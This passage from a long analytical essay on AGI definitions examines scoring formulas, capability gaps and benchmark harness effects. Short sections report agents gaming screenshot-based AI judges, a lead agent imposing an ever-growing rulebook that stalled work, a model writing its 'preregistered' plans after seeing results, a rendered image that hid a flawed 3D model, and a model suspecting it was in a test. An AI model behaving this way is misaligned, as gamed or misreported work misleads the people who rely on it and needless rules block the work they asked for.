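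Fourati's paper isn't consistent about the floor either. Its main formula sets the floor at a millionth of a point on a scale of 0 to 100, which would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10. The paper reports 16, which results from a floor of a millionth of the full scale, or 0.0001 points. The score still depends on the floor when it is averaged over exponents. With the published profile, the averaged score is about 23 with a floor of a millionth of a point and about 36 with a floor of 1 point.

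The choice of floor also changes how valuable progress in memory appears. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score to 30 takes its geometric mean to 54 with either floor, because the floor no longer applies. The gain is 39 points with the lower floor but only 16 with the higher one. Both are far more than the 3 points that the arithmetic mean gives, so the geometric mean favours fixing a severe weakness, though by how much depends on an arbitrary choice of floor.

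A very low score also reduces a geometric mean less when there are more domains. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) uses a geometric mean with the same floor to combine three measures of how stable a system's abilities are. One score at a millionth of the maximum divides the total by 100 with three measures, but only by about four with ten domains. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would therefore score 25 out of 100, which is very high if the missing ability is indispensable.

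*AI GameStore* (2026) tests models on human games. It sets the median human score in each game at 100, limits a model's score in each game to between 1 and 10,000, and takes the geometric mean. The best model reached only 8.5% of the human median overall. The geometric mean limits how much a high score in one game can make up for low scores in others, but superhuman play still counts, up to a hundred times the median. In a suite of ten games, a model that went from the median to that limit in one game would raise its total by 58%.

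### One more step in mathematics or coding

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another. The value of further progress also depends on the definition. Suppose a model already matches professionals on problems whose solutions a program can check, and then improves further on them.

| Definition of AGI | What the gain adds in mathematics | What the gain adds in coding |
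|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match an educated adult in ten domains | Nothing, since GPT-5 already had full marks | Nothing directly, since coding is not a domain |
| Morris and colleagues: reach a set percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Something only if another task crosses the percentile | Something only if another task crosses the percentile |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Little, since few jobs consist mainly of mathematics | Something, if the model overtakes humans at more paid work |
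| Chollet: acquire new skills efficiently | Nothing for a higher score alone | Nothing for a higher score alone |
| Agüera y Arcas: be general, at any level of ability | Nothing, since AGI has already arrived | Nothing, since AGI has already arrived |

OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" work, is the clearest exception to the second claim in premise 2. Suppose a system outperforms humans at 48% of work by value, then learns to maintain large software systems, which account for another 3%. It now meets the definition even if it is still as bad at interpreting images as before, because its gain in software makes up for that weakness.

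Within a single job, it is harder for strength in one skill to make up for weakness in another. A programmer has to find out what the client wants, remember last month's decisions and notice when a screen looks wrong. An assistant that writes perfect code but can't do the rest hasn't taken over the job. Being far better than humans at coding also doesn't make programming a bigger share of the economy. Once a system outperforms humans at all programming work, doing it twice as well adds nothing under the charter, unless the improvement also helps it do other jobs.

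Under the definition from Morris and colleagues, how much coding counts depends on how finely someone divides the list of tasks. If the list had forty programming tasks and five visual ones, strong performance on the programming tasks would largely make up for weak performance on the visual ones.

Only some improvements count under Chollet's definition. Learning an unfamiliar programming language from a short manual and then writing good programs in it would count, because the model would have acquired a new skill from little experience.

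### Is the ceiling in the right place?

A definition of general intelligence that uses an ordinary average needs some ceiling on domain scores, though critics can fairly object that Hendrycks and colleagues chose where to put it. Without a ceiling, a machine with ten times an adult's score in arithmetic and nothing in the other nine domains would reach 100 and might qualify as AGI.

The height of the ceiling is more open to dispute, and Fourati's 17 benchmarks, which include two sets of contest mathematics, show how much it matters. On AIME 2025, a school competition, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% and GPT-5.1 scored 94%. On MathArena Apex, a much harder set, they scored 23.4% and 1.0%. All four models in the comparison did worst on MathArena Apex, so mathematics was the bottleneck under a rule that gives most weight to weaknesses.

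If GPT-5.1 had matched Gemini 3 Pro on MathArena Apex alone, the harmonic mean of its 17 scores would have risen from about 11 to about 28, while the arithmetic mean would have risen by only 1.3 points. A strict scoring rule makes progress valuable wherever a system is furthest from full marks, so progress in mathematics can still matter under such a rule if the mathematics test is hard enough.

Full marks on MathArena Apex are a poor minimum requirement for AGI because very few people could get them. If AGI means matching an educated adult, capping the mathematics requirement around calculus is much more sensible. A higher cap is needed only if AGI must be able to do a professional mathematician's job.

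### Do different weights change the answer?

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Reynolds objects that equal weights treat very different failures as equivalent. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds instead offers illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, that give mathematics 13% and memory storage 7%.

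These weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, and mathematics would account for 23% of its improvement over GPT-4 instead of 20%. Raising the storage score from 0 to 30 would add 2.1 points to the total instead of 3. This is odd, because Reynolds objected that equal weights understate how serious it is to have no memory.

Reynolds's later paper suggests an explanation. Weights express how much an evaluator values a change over a particular range, so they may not apply outside it. Human studies mostly compare people with better and worse memories, and almost everyone in them retains something. A modest weight for memory may suit ordinary differences between people but be far too low for a machine with no lasting memory.

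However, once a system reaches the ceiling in mathematics, its capped score there cannot rise, so further progress adds nothing to the total whether mathematics has a weight of 10%, 13% or any other value. The weights still affect how much past gains in mathematics counted and how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

### Does superhuman ability have value of its own?

A proof of a famous conjecture is useful to other mathematicians even if the system that found it cannot remember a conversation. The ten-domain score does not count this value, by design. Hendrycks and colleagues say they intend the score to measure human-level cognition, not to predict economic effects.

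They also define several other kinds of AI, including superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and an AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Surplus ability in mathematics is progress toward superintelligence, although other domains would have to advance too, and exceptional coding ability could matter a great deal for cyberattacks. Superhuman mathematics and coding may therefore be very important without bringing AGI any closer. A capped AGI score will not reflect their scientific benefits or dangers, so someone who cares mainly about those should measure them directly.

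### Must a machine have the abilities of a human mind?

The case for bottlenecks rests heavily on evidence about people. Fourati cites research linking extremely uneven abilities with impairment, and research on how limits in working memory and processing speed hold back reasoning. Machines might get around limits that people cannot, so these findings do not show that machines need every human ability.

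Some of the ten domains are not necessary for general intelligence. Blind people have general intelligence, but they would get no points for visual processing, and the geometric mean with Fourati's floor would give them at most 25 out of 100. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if "every domain" means every item on this list. Memory storage is more plausibly necessary, because a system that forgets each day's work cannot learn a job or finish a long project.

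However, a model may not need to remember as people do. If it is excellent at coding, it could write and maintain its own database of events to make up for its weak memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of workarounds. They object that feeding a model very long texts in place of memory takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

Reynolds proposes a test for whether a workaround counts as real ability or an illusion. Evaluators damage the aid a system relies on, then remove it, and measure how far performance falls. In an invented example, two systems both recall facts correctly 80% of the time. The first relies on a long text it is given, and its accuracy falls to 45% when evaluators shorten the text and to 20% when they remove it. The second uses a database, and its accuracy falls to 70% when 30% of the entries are corrupt or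 missing and to 65% without the database. Reynolds would credit only the second with real ability, because it still works reasonably well without its aid.

Testing an AI without an aid makes sense if the aid is likely to fail in use, but it can be unfair if the aid is always available. Driving examiners let people wear glasses because what matters is whether they can see the road. An AI's memory database could be just as dependable, in which case the test should measure whether the whole system remembers.

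The definition already includes suitable tests, such as recalling a grocery list the user gave earlier or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. If a model using a database it had built kept passing such tests after weeks of unrelated work, it would be hard to justify scoring its storage at zero merely because human memory works differently.

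## Which abilities lag, and by how much

A model lags in a domain only if people do better on the same tasks. A score of 50% is poor if people score 90%, but outstanding if they score 10%. The model's score must also be recent, because descriptions of some of AI's best-known weaknesses are a year or more out of date. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence that compares recent model scores with human scores, which is much easier to find for reading clocks than for learning a job.

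### Learning from experience

Language models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills from experience after training. Developers finish training a model before anyone uses it and then leave its weights unchanged. A model that drafts a thousand contracts for a law firm will therefore be no better at the next one than it was at the first, whereas a person would improve with practice.

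Long context windows and memory features partly make up for this. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. If a user puts the firm's style guide in the window, the model can follow it for the rest of the session, but the next session starts with an empty window. A memory feature saves notes or past conversations, searches them when a new session begins, and copies the relevant ones into the window. An assistant with this feature can recommend a restaurant without asking again whether the user is vegetarian.

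Skills are harder to save than facts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will pay to train a model for every small task like this, whereas a new colleague would learn it from a few corrections. A written note can pass on part of what those corrections teach, but people still need practice to learn the rest.

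The size of this deficit is hard to state. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage dates from 2025. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), names two tests of how well models use context, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Both mainly check whether a model can use facts from earlier in a long series of conversations, and neither shows whether it does a job better in its third month than in its first.

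Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. One sign of progress would be a method that lets a model update its own weights as it learns new things, especially if companies used it outside the laboratory. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix every gap in the ten-domain definition except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

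### Seeing at a glance

Vision is easier to measure, because researchers can give people and models the same pictures.

| Test | Task | People | Best model | Model score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | Tell the time from a clock face | 90.1% | 50.1% | Early 2026 |
| SPACE (part) | Reason about space, for example by rotating shapes mentally | 88.9% | 70.8% | August 2025 |
| MindCube | Remember the layout of a scene | Above the model | 59.7% | August 2025 |
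| IntPhys 2 | Judge whether a video is physically possible | Nearly perfect | Just above chance | 2025 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Answer questions about pictures and clips that are obvious to people | 93.1% | 53.6% | Autumn 2026 |

The ClockBench figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as reported by R&D World. The next three rows come from Khoja and Hiscott, and the last comes from the Scale Labs and Elorian test on which GPT-6 Astra did best.

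Several of these gaps are closing fast. On ClockBench, models closed about 70% of the gap to the human score in a year, based on the later result of 66.7% that Illingworth reports. On SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024, and GPT-5 had closed 60% of the gap fifteen months later. The rows from 2025 probably understate what current models can do.

Models already do well on some visual tasks. By early 2026 they were within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts on MMMU, a set of university-level questions built around diagrams, charts and equations. They are weaker on visual questions that people answer without thinking. Astra's result on such questions is much more recent than the others, so it is the best evidence in the table that a large visual gap remains.

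Khoja and Hiscott suspect that many reasoning errors come from poor vision. Results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, support this. Leading models did worse than most humans when they saw the original images, but they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most humans when they read descriptions of the same puzzles.

Physical action is harder to judge because the available scores compare only AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. That is a large gain for one release, but a person who had learned to steer the same arms might score far higher.

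### Using a computer

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer. The model sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, for example to correct a spreadsheet or change a setting in an email program. When the test came out in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By early 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the human score on a revised version.

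The second generation of the test, which began with OSWorld 2.0 and is now at version 2.1, has two scores. The partial score gives a model credit for each part of a task it gets right, while the strict score counts only tasks it completes in full. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports, from Anthropic's technical documentation, that Fable 5.2 has a partial score of 89% and a strict score of 55%. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, scores 87% and 53%.

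Small errors are enough to produce this difference. If every task had five steps and a model got each one right 89% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 0.89⁵, or about 56%, of the tasks. Real errors are not independent, but the strict score is still the relevant one for someone who asks an assistant to book a flight, enter it in a calendar and file the receipt, because that person wants all three done.

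Even the strict score doesn't establish that models lag behind people on the new version, because Anthropic's table compares models only with each other. People missed more than a quarter of the tasks on the original test, and they would miss a larger share of a harder set.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gave an earlier estimate of the lag by applying METR's time-horizon method to existing tests in several domains, using known or estimated human working times. In July 2025 the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but on computer use their horizon was only about two minutes, roughly the time a person needs to find and rename a few files. METR thought poor tools might explain part of the difference. The two-minute figure is surely out of date after the gains on OSWorld, but it shows how misleading a single time horizon can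 be when it is based only on software tasks.

### Whole paid jobs

Most jobs combine several abilities, so a weakness in one can spoil the result. The Remote Labor Index tests this with freelance projects that clients had paid for. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out many steps, receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human graders then compare it with a professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

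In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The graders had assessed only 218 of its projects, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other models in Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%.

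Human level on this index is somewhere between 50% and 100%. It is below 100% because a second professional would not always match the first, and it is at least 50% because two equally good freelancers would each do at least as well as the other on at least half of the projects. It is probably well above 50%, because many pieces of competent work would count as equally good. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that models are 41.3% of the way to human level.

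But the rate counts every project equally, regardless of length. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. The 240 projects total over 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours each, so some are much longer than the median. If Fable 5.2 fails more often on the longer projects, it can replace much less than 41% of the working time.

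The index also allows a rough comparison with coding. On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 57% of software tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. Fable 5 scored only 16.1% on freelance projects with that median length. Part of the gap exists because passing automatic tests is easier than satisfying a client. But clients pay for the work, so the lower figure is a better guide to whether a model can do a freelancer's job.

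Graders found some defects that a quick look would miss. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building while the 3D model itself was still flawed. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human graders with AI. The AI judge ranked the models correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. Judging the work requires opening the files in professional software, which is one of the things the agents do badly.

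Models look better on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Its tasks are mostly single pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a sales presentation, with the background material supplied. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with a human one without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time, so models had roughly caught up with people on this kind of task by the end of 2025. In more recent results from GDPval-AA, a version that scores models against each other, Opus 5.5 is still ahead of Fable 5.2, according to thezvi.

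GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, such as finding out what the client wants, collecting the material and revising the document after a meeting. Scores are lower on tests that include more of this work. The University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam with more than 300 experts to test models on long professional tasks. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of them and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, while many models passed none of the hardest, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Newer models would probably do better, given how quickly scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen since.

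In science, models are also better at answering questions than at doing research. In the Stanford survey, the best models beat human chemists on average at chemistry questions. But on PaperArena, a test of reasoning over research papers, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. When models had to reproduce entire astrophysics papers, all scored below 20%.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). As with OSWorld, a model can do most of a task and still not produce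 something an employer could use.

### Judgment, and work that is hard to check

AISI's experts identify several limits, besides learning on the job, that help to explain the unfinished jobs. They say models are unreliable, lack original insight, and struggle with messy environments, tasks that take people a long time, and tasks whose results are hard to verify. A business strategy, for instance, may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell whether the strategy was responsible. Other decisions depend on taste, and AISI suggests that winning an essay competition with human judges would be a sign of progress.

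Parts of the account are out of date. It projects that models will complete month-long software tasks by 2030, on the basis that the length of task they can complete doubles about every seven months, but METR's later estimates show faster growth. Most of the experts AISI interviewed also thought that attempts to automate science had produced recycled ideas and dull hypotheses. The mathematical results of October 2026 are a strong counterexample in one field, though it is still unclear who chose the questions. AISI mainly interviewed people who believe that larger language models will be enough for AGI, so the list is what optimists about the current approach considered unsolved.

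The point about messy surroundings still has support. Anthropic once put its Claude model in charge of a real vending machine, and the business made no profit. Fable 5.2 did poorly in November 2026 on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a similar business. It paid 40% more for its stock, struggled with memory and suspected that customer complaints and failing suppliers were traps. As thezvi points out, the model was right that it was in a test, so its caution may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop, though its trouble with memory is harder to explain this way.

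Ethan Mollick, the Wharton School professor who writes One Useful Thing, tried Fable 5.2 on a range of work that month. His reports are one user's trials, but they describe failures that a score would not show. He concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, which he defined fairly narrowly as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer.

Some results were excellent. Given one instruction and no published guide, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. For a business plan, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issue. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan. But he stopped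 before launching the business, so he didn't find out whether the model could run it.

Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for an original research paper. The model found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, apparently without a similar rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but it was 182 pages long because the model had responded to every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had asked the model to register its plans in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

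The same habit nearly stopped a larger project. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese tech article, retells how teams of Fable 5.2 agents built 328 small 3D worlds for Mollick in two days. Quality varied, and three teams had independently made a whirlwind of animals, so he told them to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. The agents decided that a revised world had to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges, based on 12 screenshots. Teams then improved only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this, wrote stricter rules, and added more whenever a new problem appeared. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten.

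Mollick got production back above 30 a day by having a separate team of agents review the process. He accepts that his vague instruction was partly to blame, and human organisations produce useless rules too. But none of the AI critics that constantly checked the work had evaluated whether the process was still worthwhile.

The rulebook also shows the limits of written notes as a substitute for learning. The agents recorded lessons that lasted, but each agent had to read the whole book again, which used up much of its context window. An experienced designer would have turned most of those rules into habits and forgotten the rest.

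Models do well at some tasks that a program can't check, including persuasion, so checkability alone doesn't explain which abilities lag. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Whether an argument is persuasive depends on its audience, so a program can't check persuasiveness the way it can check a proof.

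Models have also lagged at some skills that are easy to check. A program can instantly check a clock reading, yet models were terrible at reading clocks until recently. The walk-or-drive question also has a clear answer, but when the company Opper asked 53 models a car-wash version of it in February 2026, 42 wrongly said to walk. Easy checking makes a skill easier to train, but developers still have to decide to train it, and some skills improve without easy checking.

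### Will the lag last?

Patel thinks the way companies train their models is evidence of a lasting deficit in learning on the job. Companies spend heavily on practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet. This spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, and Patel argues that if they aren't, AGI is not imminent.

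Patel accepts that teaching a model common tools such as spreadsheets once is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately. But he argues that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, which no developer can supply in advance. In December 2025, he expected companies to announce some form of continual learning within a year and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

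Other sceptics emphasise how many examples machines need. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games before it started practising by itself. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play. On this view, each lagging skill may eventually improve, but only after extensive training that a person wouldn't need.

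The opposing argument is that AI has quickly become good at things it once did badly, and that there is no clear reason why this should change now. In 2021 models could not reliably do arithmetic and could write only short pieces of code. Within five years they were proving open conjectures and working on software for hours without help. People who assumed that AI would keep improving only at what it already did well would have been badly wrong.

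Evidence since 2025 partly supports both sides. Models have caught up with people on the original OSWorld and on many of the self-contained documents in GDPval, and they have closed most of the gap in reading clocks. They still lag on whole freelance projects, but their score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark that models become impressive quickly and useful slowly. Models remain much worse than people at quick visual judgments about everyday scenes. They show little sign of learning lasting skills from their work, and Mollick's trials suggest that they still often fail to detect when their own work is too long, dull or pointless.

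Premise 3 is therefore still true, but several of the weaknesses models had in 2025 are no longer good evidence for it. The case for a lasting lag is strongest for continual learning, because better scores on fixed tasks don't show that a model can learn the next task on its own. Patel expects that solving continual learning will reveal further gaps, as happened when models learned to reason and still couldn't do most jobs.

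A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that individual models may not need to learn like people. Tens of thousands of copies could work in different companies and report where they fail. Other copies could then build exercises for the missing skills and train the model on them. The system might need a thousand times as many examples as a person and still learn a new job sooner, because the copies would collect them in parallel. The commenter conceded that this would not work for skills such as winning a war, where the system could not get that many examples.

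The proposal would also do little to help Patel's biologist if only her laboratory prepares slides that way, because there would not be a thousand similar laboratories to learn from. Whether it would produce AGI depends on the definition. Under OpenAI's charter, the system would only have to outperform people at most valuable work, however many examples it needed, whereas under Chollet's definition, needing a thousand times as many examples would itself be evidence of low intelligence.

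## Why breadth across domains is hard to measure

The claim that other domains lag depends on which domains to count, how much weight to give each one, which people to compare models with and which tests to trust. Researchers dispute all four choices, so a critic of premise 3 can argue that much of the lag comes from how it is measured. This is a serious objection, because in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning in unfamiliar games under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

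### Two lists of ten abilities

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. at DeepMind each list ten abilities, but the lists differ. DeepMind's ten are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
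|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A domain of its own | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
| Coding | Not listed | Spread over perception, generation, learning, memory and problem solving |
| Sight and hearing | Two domains | Parts of perception |
| Speed | A domain of its own | Measured alongside the ten faculties |
| Social understanding | Spread over knowledge, vision and reasoning | A faculty of its own |
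| Control of a body | Left out | Part of generation |

Mathematics is much less prominent on the DeepMind list. Burnell and colleagues put arithmetic and basic algebra under reasoning, and using mathematics to solve problems under problem solving. They propose a profile of the ten faculties with no overall total. But if each faculty had equal weight, split equally among the abilities listed under it, mathematics would count for 4% of the total, compared with 10% for Hendrycks and colleagues. Coding would count for more than it does for Hendrycks and colleagues, because algorithmic problem solving alone would count for 2%.

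The choice of list also affects where models seem to lag. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed on the ten-domain score, 7 were for speed, which Burnell and colleagues don't treat as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Another 10 were for sight and hearing, which they combine. A model that often misjudged its own abilities would be weak in an entire faculty on the DeepMind list, but Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for this.

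Neither team claims to have found the one correct list. Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines. They also note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers.

### Weights

Even people who agree on the list and on every score can disagree about which system is ahead. Here are two invented systems:

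| | Coding | Vision | Memory | Total with equal weights | Total with coding at 60% and the others at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 50 | 35 | 60 | 74 |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 67 |

B leads when coding, vision and memory have equal weights, but A overtakes it if coding's weight rises above 4/9 (about 44%) and the other two split the rest equally.

Real weighting schemes also differ a lot. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a widely used Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that version 5.0 gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. A model that gained 10 points in the coding category would rise 2.5 points on the index but gain nothing directly under the ten-domain definition. Because the tests are mainly in English text, and the company reports image and speech results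 separately, a model that learned to read clock faces perfectly would gain little or nothing on the index.

Weights only affect totals, however. No choice of weights can make A's memory as good as B's.

### Which people to compare models with

Burnell and colleagues propose measuring a system by the share of ordinary educated adults it outperforms. Most such adults have never drafted a commercial contract, so a model that writes mediocre contracts would beat nearly all of them but lag behind commercial lawyers. Using specialists as the baseline therefore lengthens the list of domains where models lag. The choice of baseline hardly matters for reading a clock, because almost any adult can do it.

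One natural standard for AGI is to beat the median adult in all ten faculties, but this can be stricter than it looks. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would meet it. The actual share would be larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but a typical adult would still fall below the median somewhere. A system slightly below the median in one faculty may be no more uneven than most people.

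### What a test measures in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines, because psychologists can make assumptions about people that may not hold for machines, such as that an adult has not read millions of pages of practice questions.

A test meant to measure one ability in a model can end up measuring something else. Psychologists often test short-term memory by asking people to repeat a string of digits read aloud, and most start to fail after about seven. A language model can simply copy the digits from its context window. Spelling questions can instead make a model look less capable than it is. A child could answer a question about the letters in a word, but models receive text in chunks that are often whole words, so the question partly tests how the software divides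 up text. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers.

That example is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a capability contortion, in which a system uses a strength to get around a weakness. One such contortion is using long context windows in place of lasting memory. They also object to developers connecting models to search tools to stop them from making things up. The answers improve, but the model may be no better at recalling what it learned in training, and it still has no store of its own experiences, which a search engine can't supply. A tester who sees only the correct answers would credit the model with an ability it lacks.

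A weakness can also hide a strength, as when poor vision lowered models' scores on Raven's puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much these problems can matter. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his definition of intelligence. The test has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, stepping on a switch changes a symbol on the far side of the screen, and the player has to notice the connection. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge is little help.

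The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score for each level on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline. The ratio is squared, so a system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the credit. Testers stop a system after five times the human number, at which point it could earn at most 4%. A system can therefore make a good deal of partial progress and still score close to zero.

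When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

| | Model | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

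According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access only to its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material when space ran out. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

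ARC Prize reports an equally large difference for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting tested. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Oddly, its standard-harness score was higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the low setting (17.5%). Perhaps a model with no private reasoning writes more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

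Reporters often missed the distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol used a different harness for each model. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

#### What the low scores were measuring

Researchers have offered three explanations of why earlier models did so badly. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and concluded that the models failed to build a working theory of each game. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern. In another game, it beat the first level despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then got stuck on the second because it kept the same mistaken idea.

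OpenAI blames the harness for much of Sol's trouble, based on its experiment. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) blames perception, because models usually receive each picture as 4,096 numbers, which makes it hard to see what is next to what. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the opening level of one game in this form after 200 to 300 actions. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it saw an image, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write programs. People needed about 10.

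Banwait tried each format only once, on one level with one model, so this is weak evidence. OpenAI tripled Sol's score while still sending the pictures as text, which suggests that perception was not Sol's main obstacle. Its remaining failures could still come from perception or from the poor theories that ARC Prize describes.

ARC Prize rejects the perception explanation because a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. That argument isn't conclusive, because the model's coding skill may have made up for its trouble with seeing. ARC Prize later compared the Duke harness to one in which a model writes and runs Python programs, and a program can pick out the objects in a grid of numbers. If coding did make up for poor perception, this was a capability contortion, and a fragile one, because Opus 4.6 scored 0% on another game with and without the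 harness.

The low score of 0.5% could have come from a deficit in reasoning, memory or vision. These are different domains, so nobody could have told from the score alone which one was lagging.

#### What people score

When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, it means that at least two people beat each game, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Ten people tried each game, so as many as eight may have failed. The baseline for the number of actions includes only people who finished the level.

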